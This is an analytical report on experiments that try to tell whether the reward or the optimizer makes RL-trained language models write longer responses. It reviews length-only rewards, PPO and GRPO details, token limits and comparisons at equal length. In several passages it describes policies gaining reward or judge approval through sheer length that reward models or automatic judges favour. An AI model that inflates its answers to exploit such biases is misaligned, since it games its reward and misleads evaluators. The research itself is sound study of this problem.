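# How experiments tell whether the reward or the optimizer makes a language model's responses longer

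## Why responses grow during training, and what an attribution claim asserts

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make responses with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards usually come from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses in which a person marked the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from a program that checks responses, for example by testing whether the answer to a math problem is correct. With both methods, responses often get longer during training. Researchers measure this length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

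Papers disagree about why responses grow, and the favoured explanation has changed with the training method. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists six earlier RLHF papers that saw outputs lengthen, and says this work "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO" (proximal policy optimization, the usual RLHF optimizer). That is slightly unfair to the oldest paper on the list. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which studies summaries of Reddit posts, treats length as a confounder of summary quality and reports that its own reward model leaned towards longer summaries. Where a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model picked the improved version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges.

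*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for RLHF methods, reports output lengths that fit poorly with the PPO explanation. The average was 278 characters for the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, from which reinforcement learning starts, and 637 after PPO (the text prints "tokens" for the second figure, presumably meaning characters). Best-of-16 sampling, which draws sixteen responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, gave 570 without updating the model, so selection alone could produce most of the growth.

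The argument resumed in January 2025 over DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, using a rule-based reward for correct answers and correct format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that average response length on the training set grew throughout the run, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper calls the growth in length "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" and ties it to reflection and the exploration of alternative solutions. Many readers took the longer responses as a sign of better reasoning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that the optimizer may have produced part of the growth, because the loss divides by response length. They also found that R1-Zero's responses to a set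 of mathematics questions were not necessarily more accurate when they included self-reflection.

DeepSeek's own training details include another possible cause of the longer responses. DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and performance jumped at that step. This change is an external modification in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

### One training step

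A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt $q$ and the tokens $o_{<t}$ written so far, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ to every possible next token, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over whole responses $o$. A response ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the token limit. Nothing inside the model fixes the length in advance, so training can change the length only by changing the probability that the response continues at each position.

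At the start of each training step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. R1-Zero used 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, for a total of 512 responses. A reward model or a checking program then scores every response. The scores determine each response's advantage, which is how much better it did than a baseline, roughly the expected score on that prompt. The optimizer then changes $\theta$ to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, and the next step samples from the changed policy.

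The quantity to maximize is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R(q,o)\big],$$

with $R(q,o)$ the reward of response $o$ to prompt $q$. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the optimizer needs a gradient that it can estimate from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the derivation. The identity $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$ turns the gradient of an expectation into an expectation, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. That gives the policy gradient,

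$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \hat A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right],$$

where $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\hat A_t$ the estimated advantage at token $t$. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient as it was, provided the baseline does not depend on the token drawn, and it makes the estimate less noisy. The sum has $|o|$ terms. A response of 2,000 tokens contributes ten times as many as a response of 200, and a good part of the later dispute concerns what an optimizer does about that.

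### The PPO and GRPO objectives

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so the policy under training drifts away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that wrote them. A probability ratio corrects for the drift:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}.$$

Written for language-model responses, the objective is

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)\right].$$

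The function $\operatorname{clip}$ replaces any ratio $\rho_t$ outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. When the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes $1+\epsilon$, and when the advantage is negative, it stops rising once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. Beyond those points, the optimizer gains nothing from that token by moving the ratio further in the same direction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports its best results on simulated robots with $\epsilon = 0.2$, and it averages over time steps instead of summing. In the version it describes with fixed-length segments, averaging only rescales the objective by a constant. Language model responses differ in length, so the choice between averaging and summing affects more than the objective's scale.

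PPO's advantages come from a second network, the value model $V$, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. Let $r_t$ be the reward at token $t$ and $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$ the amount by which the forecast was off at that token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors with decaying weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

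The discount $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the sum gives later terms. The response's score is added only at the last token, but every token, including the last, receives a KL penalty $-\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q,o_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q,o_{<t})\big)$. This penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

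*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ and gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If one response in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each token of the correct response gets +1.73 and each token of the wrong ones −0.58. Token $t$ of response $i$ then contributes

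$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t},$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio from before for that token, and $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy there. GRPO averages these terms within each response and then over the group:

$$L_i = \frac{\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}, \qquad J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right].$$

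The factor $1/|o_i|$ in $L_i$ is length normalization: it divides a response's loss by its number of tokens.

*DeepSeek-R1* prints GRPO in a shorter form, with one probability ratio for the whole response and no $1/|o_i|$. The formula therefore doesn't show how the code behind R1-Zero averaged its tokens, and any explanation of that run by length normalization depends on this detail.

### Four kinds of cause

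A reward model can favour length itself. The people who label preference data may like longer answers, as the annotators in *AlpacaFarm* did, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to use length as an easy way to predict approval. The policy then gains reward by writing more, whether or not the extra text is helpful.

A correctness reward has no term for length, but longer reasoning may help a model earn it. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) describes a policy that reasons about a problem and then writes code. Its main reward depends on whether a solver gets the right result from that code. As accuracy rose, the reasoning got longer but the code did not. A general pressure towards length would presumably have lengthened both, but code has less room for padding, so the evidence is only suggestive.

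Responses can also shrink during training with correctness rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median length fell during RLVR on Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. One would expect this when the starting model already writes more than the task needs.

Optimizer choices are a mixed bag, and at least five of them could plausibly move length:

- Loss aggregation is the rule for averaging token losses over a response, a group and a batch. Length normalization belongs here; it weakens the push on each token of a long response, upwards or downwards.
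- Advantage scaling changes which prompts count. In a group of sixteen with one correct response the standard deviation is 0.24, against 0.5 with eight correct, so GRPO's division roughly doubles the relative weight of the lopsided group. If hard prompts draw long responses, average length can shift with the weights.
- Clipping removes tokens from the update. If it removes more of them from bad responses than from good ones, the good ones dominate what is left.
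- The KL penalty adds up over a response in PPO. At an average log-ratio of 0.05 per token, a 200-token response pays $10\beta$ and a 2,000-token response pays $100\beta$. DeepSeek's supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), suggests that this may hold length down under PPO. In GRPO the penalty sits inside the average over tokens and does not accumulate in the same way.
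- Value estimation decides how far back the final score reaches. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the forecast error at the last token enters the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier with weight $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%; nearly everything else that the early token learns from is the value model's forecasts. The same supplement finds PPO far behind GRPO on a mathematics task at $\lambda = 0.95$ and close to it at $\lambda = 1$. That comparison concerns performance, and its bearing on length is an inference.

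The training setup is easy to overlook because it appears in neither the reward formula nor the optimizer's. If a response that hits the token limit earns zero because it never reached its answer, a pure correctness reward works as a length penalty near the limit, and raising the limit lifts that penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys replications and shows how much their practice varies. Light-R1 allowed 24,000 tokens and its responses settled near 9,000; DAPO allowed 16,000 and settled near 5,000; DeepScaleR raised its limit in stages from 8,000 to 24,000. Some projects leave cut-off responses out of the update. Skywork-OR1 tried this, saw no better scaling in later training, and went back to counting them. Prompt difficulty is another part of the setup that matters, because a policy trained on easy questions has little to gain from long reasoning.

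The boundaries between these causes are partly a matter of convention. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides them into reward-driven and loss-driven, and counts the choice of training data as reward-driven. Shen and colleagues count everything from the raw score to the finished advantage as the "reward side", which makes GRPO's replacement of the value model a change to the reward. In this report, "reward" means the number a response receives, and anything done to that number afterwards belongs to the optimizer. The same experiment can seem to support opposite conclusions under different conventions, so readers comparing papers have to check which one each paper uses.

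### Two questions that often get merged

"Length explains the result" can mean that some component of training made the responses longer, or that the measured improvement in reward, win rate or accuracy came from the added length. Evidence for one claim may not support or weaken the other.

In experiments with a small vision-language model, response length and accuracy did not move together. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from an instruction-tuned model sharply shortened responses in the early phase while accuracy improved. When the experimenters then added a reward for longer responses, length grew substantially but benchmark accuracy stayed about the same. The cause of the growth in this second run is known because the experimenters introduced it. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning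 Models* (2025) reports that with several methods of encouraging length, responses grew and performance suffered, except in the variant that rewarded reasoning actions instead of length. Neither result shows that length is useless when it arises some other way, since a policy encouraged to write more may simply pad its responses.

When improvement is measured by human or simulated preferences, the judges may themselves favor long answers. Singhal and colleagues found that PPO with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gain in simulated preference that a learned reward model had given. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, after controlling for length, the preference for its policies' summaries over human-written references fell by about 5%, to roughly 65% for the larger model. This result helps show how much of the improvement came from length, but not whether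 the reward model or PPO made the summaries longer.

### Control runs and interactions

A claim that a component made responses longer is a comparison between two training runs, one with the component and a control run without it. Everything else should be the same in both runs, including the starting model, prompts, sampling settings and number of steps. Repeating each version with several random seeds helps separate the component's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

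No one has published a control of this kind for R1-Zero's token limit. Comparing response lengths before and after step 8,200 gives fairly persuasive evidence that the change in the limit caused the jump there, because the timing is so exact, but it doesn't show what caused the long climb before it.

When two training runs differ in only one component, a difference in their response lengths can be attributed to that component. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) plots length under three reward configurations. With plain GRPO and an outcome reward, length collapsed towards zero. With the full method, which adds a rubric-based reward for the reasoning process and a length penalty, length stayed stable. With the full method minus the penalty, length grew without bound. The last two runs differ only in the penalty, so the penalty restrained length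 in the full method. Plain GRPO and the full method differ in two components, so comparing those two runs alone can't show which component prevented the collapse.

A control that shows no difference also needs careful interpretation. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares clean rewards with noisy ones and finds that length falls along similar paths under both, but it explicitly declines to conclude that noise has no effect on length.

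Even a clean control measures a total effect. After the first update the two policies differ, so they write different responses, receive different rewards and hit the token limit at different rates. If an experiment changes only the loss, the rewards the policies receive will also differ by step 100. The gap in final length includes the effects of all these differences.

An interaction is a case in which the effect of one component depends on the setting of another. An idealized update makes the reason plain. Suppose training could multiply each response's probability by $\exp(\eta\, w(o)\, A(o))$ and then renormalize, where $\eta$ is a small step size, $A(o)$ the advantage, and $w(o)$ the weight that the optimizer gives to a response, for instance $1/|o|$. To first order, the expected length then changes by

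$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[|o|] \approx \eta \operatorname{Cov}\big(|o|,\ w(o)\,A(o)\big).$$

With equal weights, responses grow when longer ones have above-average rewards. In general, the reward acts through $A$ and the optimizer through $w$, and the formula multiplies the two, so if every advantage is zero, $w$ has no effect. Real networks share parameters across responses, so the formula does not predict actual runs, but it shows that separate contributions from the reward and the optimizer need not sum to the total change in length.

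In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, the same optimizer made a model's responses longer when the model was trained on a mixture of two datasets, but much shorter when it was trained on only one of them. The paper argues that averaging the loss within each response favors shorter responses when most answers are correct and longer ones when most are wrong. If so, the claim that this loss makes responses longer is incomplete without the accuracy at which it holds.

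An attribution claim might be that growth was "70% reward, 30% optimizer". The invented figures below give the growth in tokens for each combination of two rewards and two losses.

| | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | +100 | +300 |

From the top left cell, changing the reward first adds 100 tokens and then changing the loss adds 200, so the reward's share is a third. If the loss is changed first, it adds nothing and the reward then adds all 300, so the reward's share is 100%. Both calculations are correct. The Shapley value from game theory averages over the two orders and gives two thirds, but the averaging is a convention and doesn't reflect any further fact about training. If the bottom right cell were +100, so that Loss 2 changed nothing in either row, the two orders would agree and the share would have a definite value relative to the chosen starting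 point.

In *AlpacaFarm*, best-of-16 added 292 characters, or 81% of the 359 that PPO added. Calling that 81% the reward model's share would be the same mistake, because sixteen is an arbitrary number of samples. The reward model tended to select longer answers, so best-of-4 would probably have given a smaller share and best-of-1024 a larger one, even with the same reward model and PPO run.

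## Training on a reward for length alone

The *AlpacaFarm* reward model favoured longer answers but also responded to other features of the text, so its scores cannot show how much of a policy's gain came from length. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward computed only from the token count. PPO training on this reward reproduced most of the gain in simulated preference. The experiment dates from 2023 and used a model that is small and weak by current standards.

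### Models, datasets and judges

Every policy started from a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. Singhal and colleagues worked with three preference datasets:

- WebGPT has open-ended questions that call for a paragraph or so. People compared the answers in 19,600 pairs, and the average answer has 169 tokens.
- Stack has technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites. In each of 100,000 pairs, the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. Answers average 236 tokens.
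- RLCD has multi-turn conversations with synthetic preferences. A language model wrote both responses in each of 40,000 pairs, with prompts that steered one towards being helpful and the other away from it. Responses average only 45 tokens.

For the standard runs, the experimenters trained a reward model on each dataset and optimized against it with PPO. The length-only runs kept the standard KL penalty, with coefficient $\beta = 0.04$. Training generally took 150 to 200 steps, with 64 responses per step.

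Each policy then answered 500 held-out prompts per dataset. A panel of twelve simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm*, built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the older text-davinci-003, picked the better of two responses. A win rate of 58% over the SFT model means the panel chose the policy's response on 58% of the prompts.

### The reward formula

The length-only reward has a target length $L$:

$$R(o) = 1 - \left|\frac{\operatorname{len}(o)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

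The reward rises linearly from 0 for an empty response to 1 at the target length, then falls at the same rate. The target was 156 tokens on WebGPT and 120 on RLCD. Versions of the paper give the Stack target as either 200 or 250. I think 250 is more plausible, because the SFT model already averaged 203 tokens on Stack and the trained policy reached 252. With a target of 200, that growth would have lowered the reward from about 0.99 to 0.74.

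On WebGPT, the formula's penalty for exceeding the target length never applied, because training cut responses off at the target of 156 tokens. The reward was therefore the token count divided by 156, and a response that would have run to 300 tokens still earned the full reward. The limit at test time was 256 tokens, which is how some policies could average more than 156.

### Lengths and win rates

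Besides the two PPO runs, Singhal and colleagues tested length-only PPO without the KL penalty, and a baseline that uses no reinforcement learning but draws eight responses from the SFT model and keeps the longest. The table gives the average response length in tokens and the win rate over the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
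| Length-only PPO | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

On WebGPT, standard PPO gained 8 points over an even split and length-only PPO gained 6, so the length-only reward reproduced 75% of the gain. On the other two datasets, length-only PPO gained slightly more than standard PPO, with 9 points against 8 on Stack and 14 against 13 on RLCD.

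These shares are much less exact than they look. If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, a win rate $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}},$$

which is 2.2 percentage points at $p = 0.58$. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 3.1 points, or somewhat less if the two policies tend to win on the same prompts. A gap of 1 or 2 points therefore can't tell us which reward is better on a given dataset. The 75% is worse off still, since it divides one noisy number by another, and its standard error is around 35 percentage points. And this is only the error from sampling prompts; variation between training runs comes on top.

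Averaging over all three datasets gives a more reliable comparison. The policy trained on length alone and the one trained on the learned reward each won 59.7% of their comparisons with the SFT model, a gain of 9.7 points over an even split. The difference between them is zero with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a true advantage of more than 3.5 points for the learned reward would be surprising. On this measure, it is fair to say that training on length alone reproduces most of the gain.

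The paper also compares the two policies directly, and the result is less favourable to length. Against standard PPO, length-only PPO won 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. The SFT model won 42%, 42% and 37% against the same opponent. The length-only reward therefore closed 6 of the 8 points between the SFT model's win rate and an even split on WebGPT, and 11 of 13 on RLCD, but only 1 of 8 on Stack. Across the three datasets, it closed 18 of 29 points, or 62%. Standard PPO won an average of 53.7% of its comparisons with length-only PPO, nearly three standard errors above an even split.

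The Stack result is hard to reconcile with the table. Two policies that beat the SFT model by almost the same margin should be about evenly matched, but one beat the other 57% to 43%. Chance may explain part of this mismatch, which is only about two standard errors when the noise in all three comparisons is included. The judges may also notice faults in a long answer when they compare it with another long answer, but overlook them when the alternative is short. The two policies averaged 252 and 257 tokens, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain the result. On Stack, the policy trained on the learned reward seems to have learned something that the policy trained on token count did not.

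### The shorter policy that won

Judges did not simply prefer longer answers, since length-only PPO won more of its comparisons than the longest of eight samples did, with shorter answers. On WebGPT, length-only PPO averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, while the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. On RLCD, length-only PPO averaged 98 tokens and won 64%, while the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens and won 52%. These gaps of 8 and 12 points are about two and a half and four standard errors, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Large increases in length also did not always raise the win rate much. On WebGPT, standard PPO wrote almost twice as much as length-only PPO, but its win rate was only two points higher.

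So PPO on a token count changed the responses in a way that the judges liked and that average length doesn't capture. Singhal and colleagues suggest the KL penalty as a possible explanation. A policy can raise its token count with repetition or filler, but the penalty lowers the reward for text that is improbable under the SFT model. The policy may therefore lose the least reward by lengthening its responses the way the SFT model does in its fuller answers, such as by adding an explanation or a further example.

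The runs without the penalty were meant to test this, and they support it mainly on one dataset. Removing the penalty lowered the results by 3 points on WebGPT and 1 on Stack, both within the noise, and by 13 on RLCD. Even the RLCD drop is ambiguous because the length also rose, from 98 tokens to 163, far beyond the target of 120. Under the formula, a response of 163 tokens earns 0.64 and one of 98 earns 0.82, so the unpenalized policy also did worse on the reward it was trained on, at least at test time. It may have lost because it drifted into poor text, because it overshot the target, or because the optimization went wrong.

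Closeness to the SFT model can't be the whole explanation either. Choosing the longest of $n$ samples gives a policy whose KL divergence from the SFT model is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 1.2 for $n = 8$. For the PPO run one can work out a rough ceiling. PPO maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so if training improved this objective at all, the divergence must be smaller than the reward gained divided by $\beta$. On WebGPT the average response grew by 18 tokens, which is worth $18/156 \approx 0.12$ in reward, and dividing by 0.04 gives about 2.9. (This treats test lengths as a stand-in for training lengths.) The longest-of-eight baseline was therefore very close to the SFT model as well, and still lost.

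A more likely difference is how the two methods make responses longer. The baseline picks the longest of eight samples for each prompt, and at a temperature of 0.9 that will often be one that rambled or failed to stop. PPO updates parameters shared across prompts, so it has to find changes that lengthen responses to many of them. Cut-off answers could also have hurt the baseline, but it won 57% on Stack, where its average of 249 tokens means that most answers must have been at or near the 256-token limit.

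PPO may also have concentrated the policy's probability on fewer continuations. At a fixed sampling temperature, a more concentrated policy makes fewer odd word choices, as the SFT model would at a lower temperature, and judges could prefer the resulting text regardless of the training reward. Sampling the SFT model at several lower temperatures would test this and take little compute, but Singhal and colleagues do not report doing so. They do raise the broader possibility that PPO on length itself improves quality, which is compatible with both this account and the one about shared habits.

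### Whether the learned reward works through length

The experiment shows that the measured gain did not require a learned reward, but much of the later literature takes it to show more. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on shortening the answers of vision-language models, cites it under the heading that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF. The paper gives the familiar explanation that the reward model learns a length bias from its preference data. That may well be true of these reward models, and Singhal and colleagues have other evidence for it from comparing rewards at equal length, but the length-only run alone can't establish it. Two different rewards can produce equal gains in different ways, and on WebGPT the policies visibly differed, with one ending at 230 tokens and the other at 118.

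A similar substitution in mathematics makes the gap in the inference easier to see. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and never checked whether its answers were right. The policy earned 1 for a correctly formatted answer plus a length reward that depends on $x$, the response's length as a fraction of the maximum:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x > p. \end{cases}$$

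With the default $p = 0.5$, the length reward peaks at half the maximum length and falls to −1 at the maximum. Training on format and length together raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for a policy trained on correctness. The format reward alone reached 51.6%, so most of the gain didn't need the length term. Across the six base models that Xin and colleagues tried, adding the length term to the format reward raised accuracy by 0.1 to 5.3 points. Responses got steadily shorter under the correctness reward, so that reward didn't work by making them longer. Under the format-and-length reward, they shrank at first and then grew.

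The experiment also cannot show whether the judges preferred the longer answers for their quality or for their length. Singhal and colleagues note that longer outputs are often more informative, so a judge who prefers them may be right. Automatic judges do have a length bias, however. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that correcting AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a language model as judge, for length raised its agreement with the human-voted Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examines models trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. These models improved under an evaluation designed to control for length, but the ordinary evaluation exaggerated the improvement. The longest-of-eight baseline failed on WebGPT, which suggests that the 2023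 panel's bias was not overwhelming, or that it disappears when the extra text is bad enough.

The experiment also doesn't show how much length the optimizer adds, because a reward for length will lengthen responses under almost any working optimizer. Isolating PPO's own contribution would require a run with a reward that doesn't favor longer responses. The paper's two length-only runs do isolate the effect of one optimizer setting, since they differ only in the KL penalty. Removing the penalty added 49 tokens on WebGPT and 65 on RLCD, so it had been limiting length considerably there. On Stack, removing it changed almost nothing, presumably because responses were already at the limit.

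This also affects the comparison with standard PPO. Both runs used $\beta = 0.04$, but their rewards were on different scales. On WebGPT the learned reward rose by 0.70, from −0.45 to 0.25, about six times the 0.12 that the length-only policy gained. The same coefficient therefore had a much larger effect on the length-only run. Its policy may have stopped at 118 tokens, well short of its target, for this reason rather than because a learned reward favours length more strongly than a token count does. A fairer comparison would have matched the two runs on their divergence from the SFT model, or rescaled the rewards to a common range.

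### Later experiments with stronger reward models

No one appears to have published a direct replication with a modern reward model. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 come close to one, and based on them, the original result seems plausible for its time but doubtful as a general rule.

Stronger reward models can still lengthen responses. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) used Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open reward model of that year, as the reward in GRPO, saw average length increase significantly and suspected a length bias. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes subtracting a linear penalty on answer length for the same reason. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), however, whether responses grew or shrank depended on the training prompts. The untrained model averaged 668 tokens on AlpacaEval. After training against a reward model, the average fell to 400 tokens with mathematics prompts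 and rose to 729 with chat prompts. If the reward model had mainly rewarded length, answers should have become longer in both cases.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) nearly reverses the 2023 experiment by keeping the learned reward and removing the incentive to write more. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled according to length, responses stayed near their original length, at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, which the paper calls comparable to or stronger than the gain from ordinary GRPO. This large gain without longer responses is compatible with Singhal and colleagues' finding that a reward for length could be enough to produce most of a measured gain, and both findings could hold for the same model.

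Recent papers use length-only baselines to study other questions. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) includes a GRPO run whose only reward is closeness to a desired length, much like the 2023 formula, but no learned reward model to compare it with. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trains reward models on the longest tenth of a preference dataset. Selecting by length worked better than selecting at random but clearly worse than the paper's own method.

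The best-controlled relative is an experiment by Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, who replaced an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with BLEU, an old metric from machine translation. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a response shares with a reference answer:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right).$$

Here $p_n$ is the proportion of the response's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $w_n$ is a weight. The brevity penalty BP equals 1 for a response longer than the reference and $\exp(1 - r/c)$ otherwise, where $r$ is the reference's length and $c$ is the response's. The penalty reduces the score of a response half as long as the reference to 37% of what it would otherwise be, so BLEU depends partly on length but mostly on wording.

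Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the learned reward raised its average over four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 45.9. Training on BLEU instead raised it to 44.6, which is 89% of that gain. On Qwen2.5-3B, BLEU produced 61% of the learned reward's gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, neither reward helped much, and BLEU did slightly better. A random reward left the 7B model at 35.3 and made the 3B model worse, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with any reward would have produced the gain. It doesn't rule out the concentration effect suggested for the 2023 run, because these benchmarks took the most probable token at every step, so a more concentrated distribution would hardly affect the scores.

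Matching gains from a simple reward and a learned one can't identify what the learned reward model responds to. The length-only run is often taken to show that a learned reward works through length, but the same reasoning would imply that the Skywork model works through word overlap, because a reward for shared phrases matched its gains in another experiment.

Chang and colleagues also measured how often different scoring rules agree with human choices on Chatbot Arena conversations. Always preferring the longer response agreed 65.1% of the time, and the Skywork reward model agreed 76.7% of the time. Length's improvement over chance was therefore a little over half of Skywork's, which suggests that a policy trained on length alone would now fall further behind one trained on a learned reward than it did in 2023. But agreement with people does not reliably predict training results. When they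 trained on BLEU with reference answers from five different models, the correlation between a reference source's agreement with people and the trained model's score was only 0.34. One more training run in their setup, with token count as the reward instead of BLEU, would show how far behind a length-only policy falls.

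## Comparing policies at equal response length

The length-only run involved changing the reward and training a new policy. Researchers can also compare existing policies' responses at equal length to see how much of the improvement remains. They have done this by grouping responses by length, by using regression to estimate and remove the effect of length, and by asking every policy to write to the same length.

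None of these methods can show why length rose, because they use only the finished policies' responses. Two training runs that lengthened responses for different reasons but ended with the same policy would give the same result in every comparison at equal length.

### Sorting responses into length buckets

Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses of the SFT model and of the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide and averaged the reward model's scores within each bucket. Let $\bar r_b$ be the SFT model's average reward in bucket $b$ and $n_b$ its number of responses there, and let $\bar r'_b$ and $n'_b$ be the same quantities for the trained policy. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is the average difference within buckets, weighted by the number of responses from both policies combined:

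$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b + n'_b}{N + N'}\,\big(\bar r'_b - \bar r_b\big),$$

where $N$ and $N'$ are the total numbers of responses. An invented example with two buckets and 100 responses per policy shows how it works.

| | Short responses | Long responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 80, reward 0 | 20, reward 1 | 0.2 |
| Trained policy | 20, reward 0.1 | 80, reward 1.1 | 0.9 |

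The total gain is 0.7. Within each bucket the trained policy scores 0.1 higher, so the NRG is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 arises because the trained policy writes 60 more long responses in every 100, and long responses score 1 point more than short ones under either policy.

The total always splits exactly like this if the two policies have equally many responses and both have some in every bucket. With $p_b$ and $p'_b$ for the shares of each policy's responses that fall in bucket $b$,

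$$\Delta R = \sum_b \frac{p_b + p'_b}{2}\big(\bar r'_b - \bar r_b\big) + \sum_b \frac{\bar r_b + \bar r'_b}{2}\big(p'_b - p_b\big).$$

The first sum is the NRG and the second is the gain from the shift in length. Averaging the two policies' shares is a convention, like the Shapley value for two rewards and two losses. Suppose training had left the reward for short responses at 0 and raised the reward for long ones from 1 to 1.5, with the same counts as before. The total gain would be 1.0 and the NRG 0.25. The NRG would be 0.10 if we used only the SFT model's shares as weights, and 0.40 if we used only the trained policy's shares.

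Singhal and colleagues report these values for their three datasets. The last row comes from a second set of PPO runs with a stronger KL penalty.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
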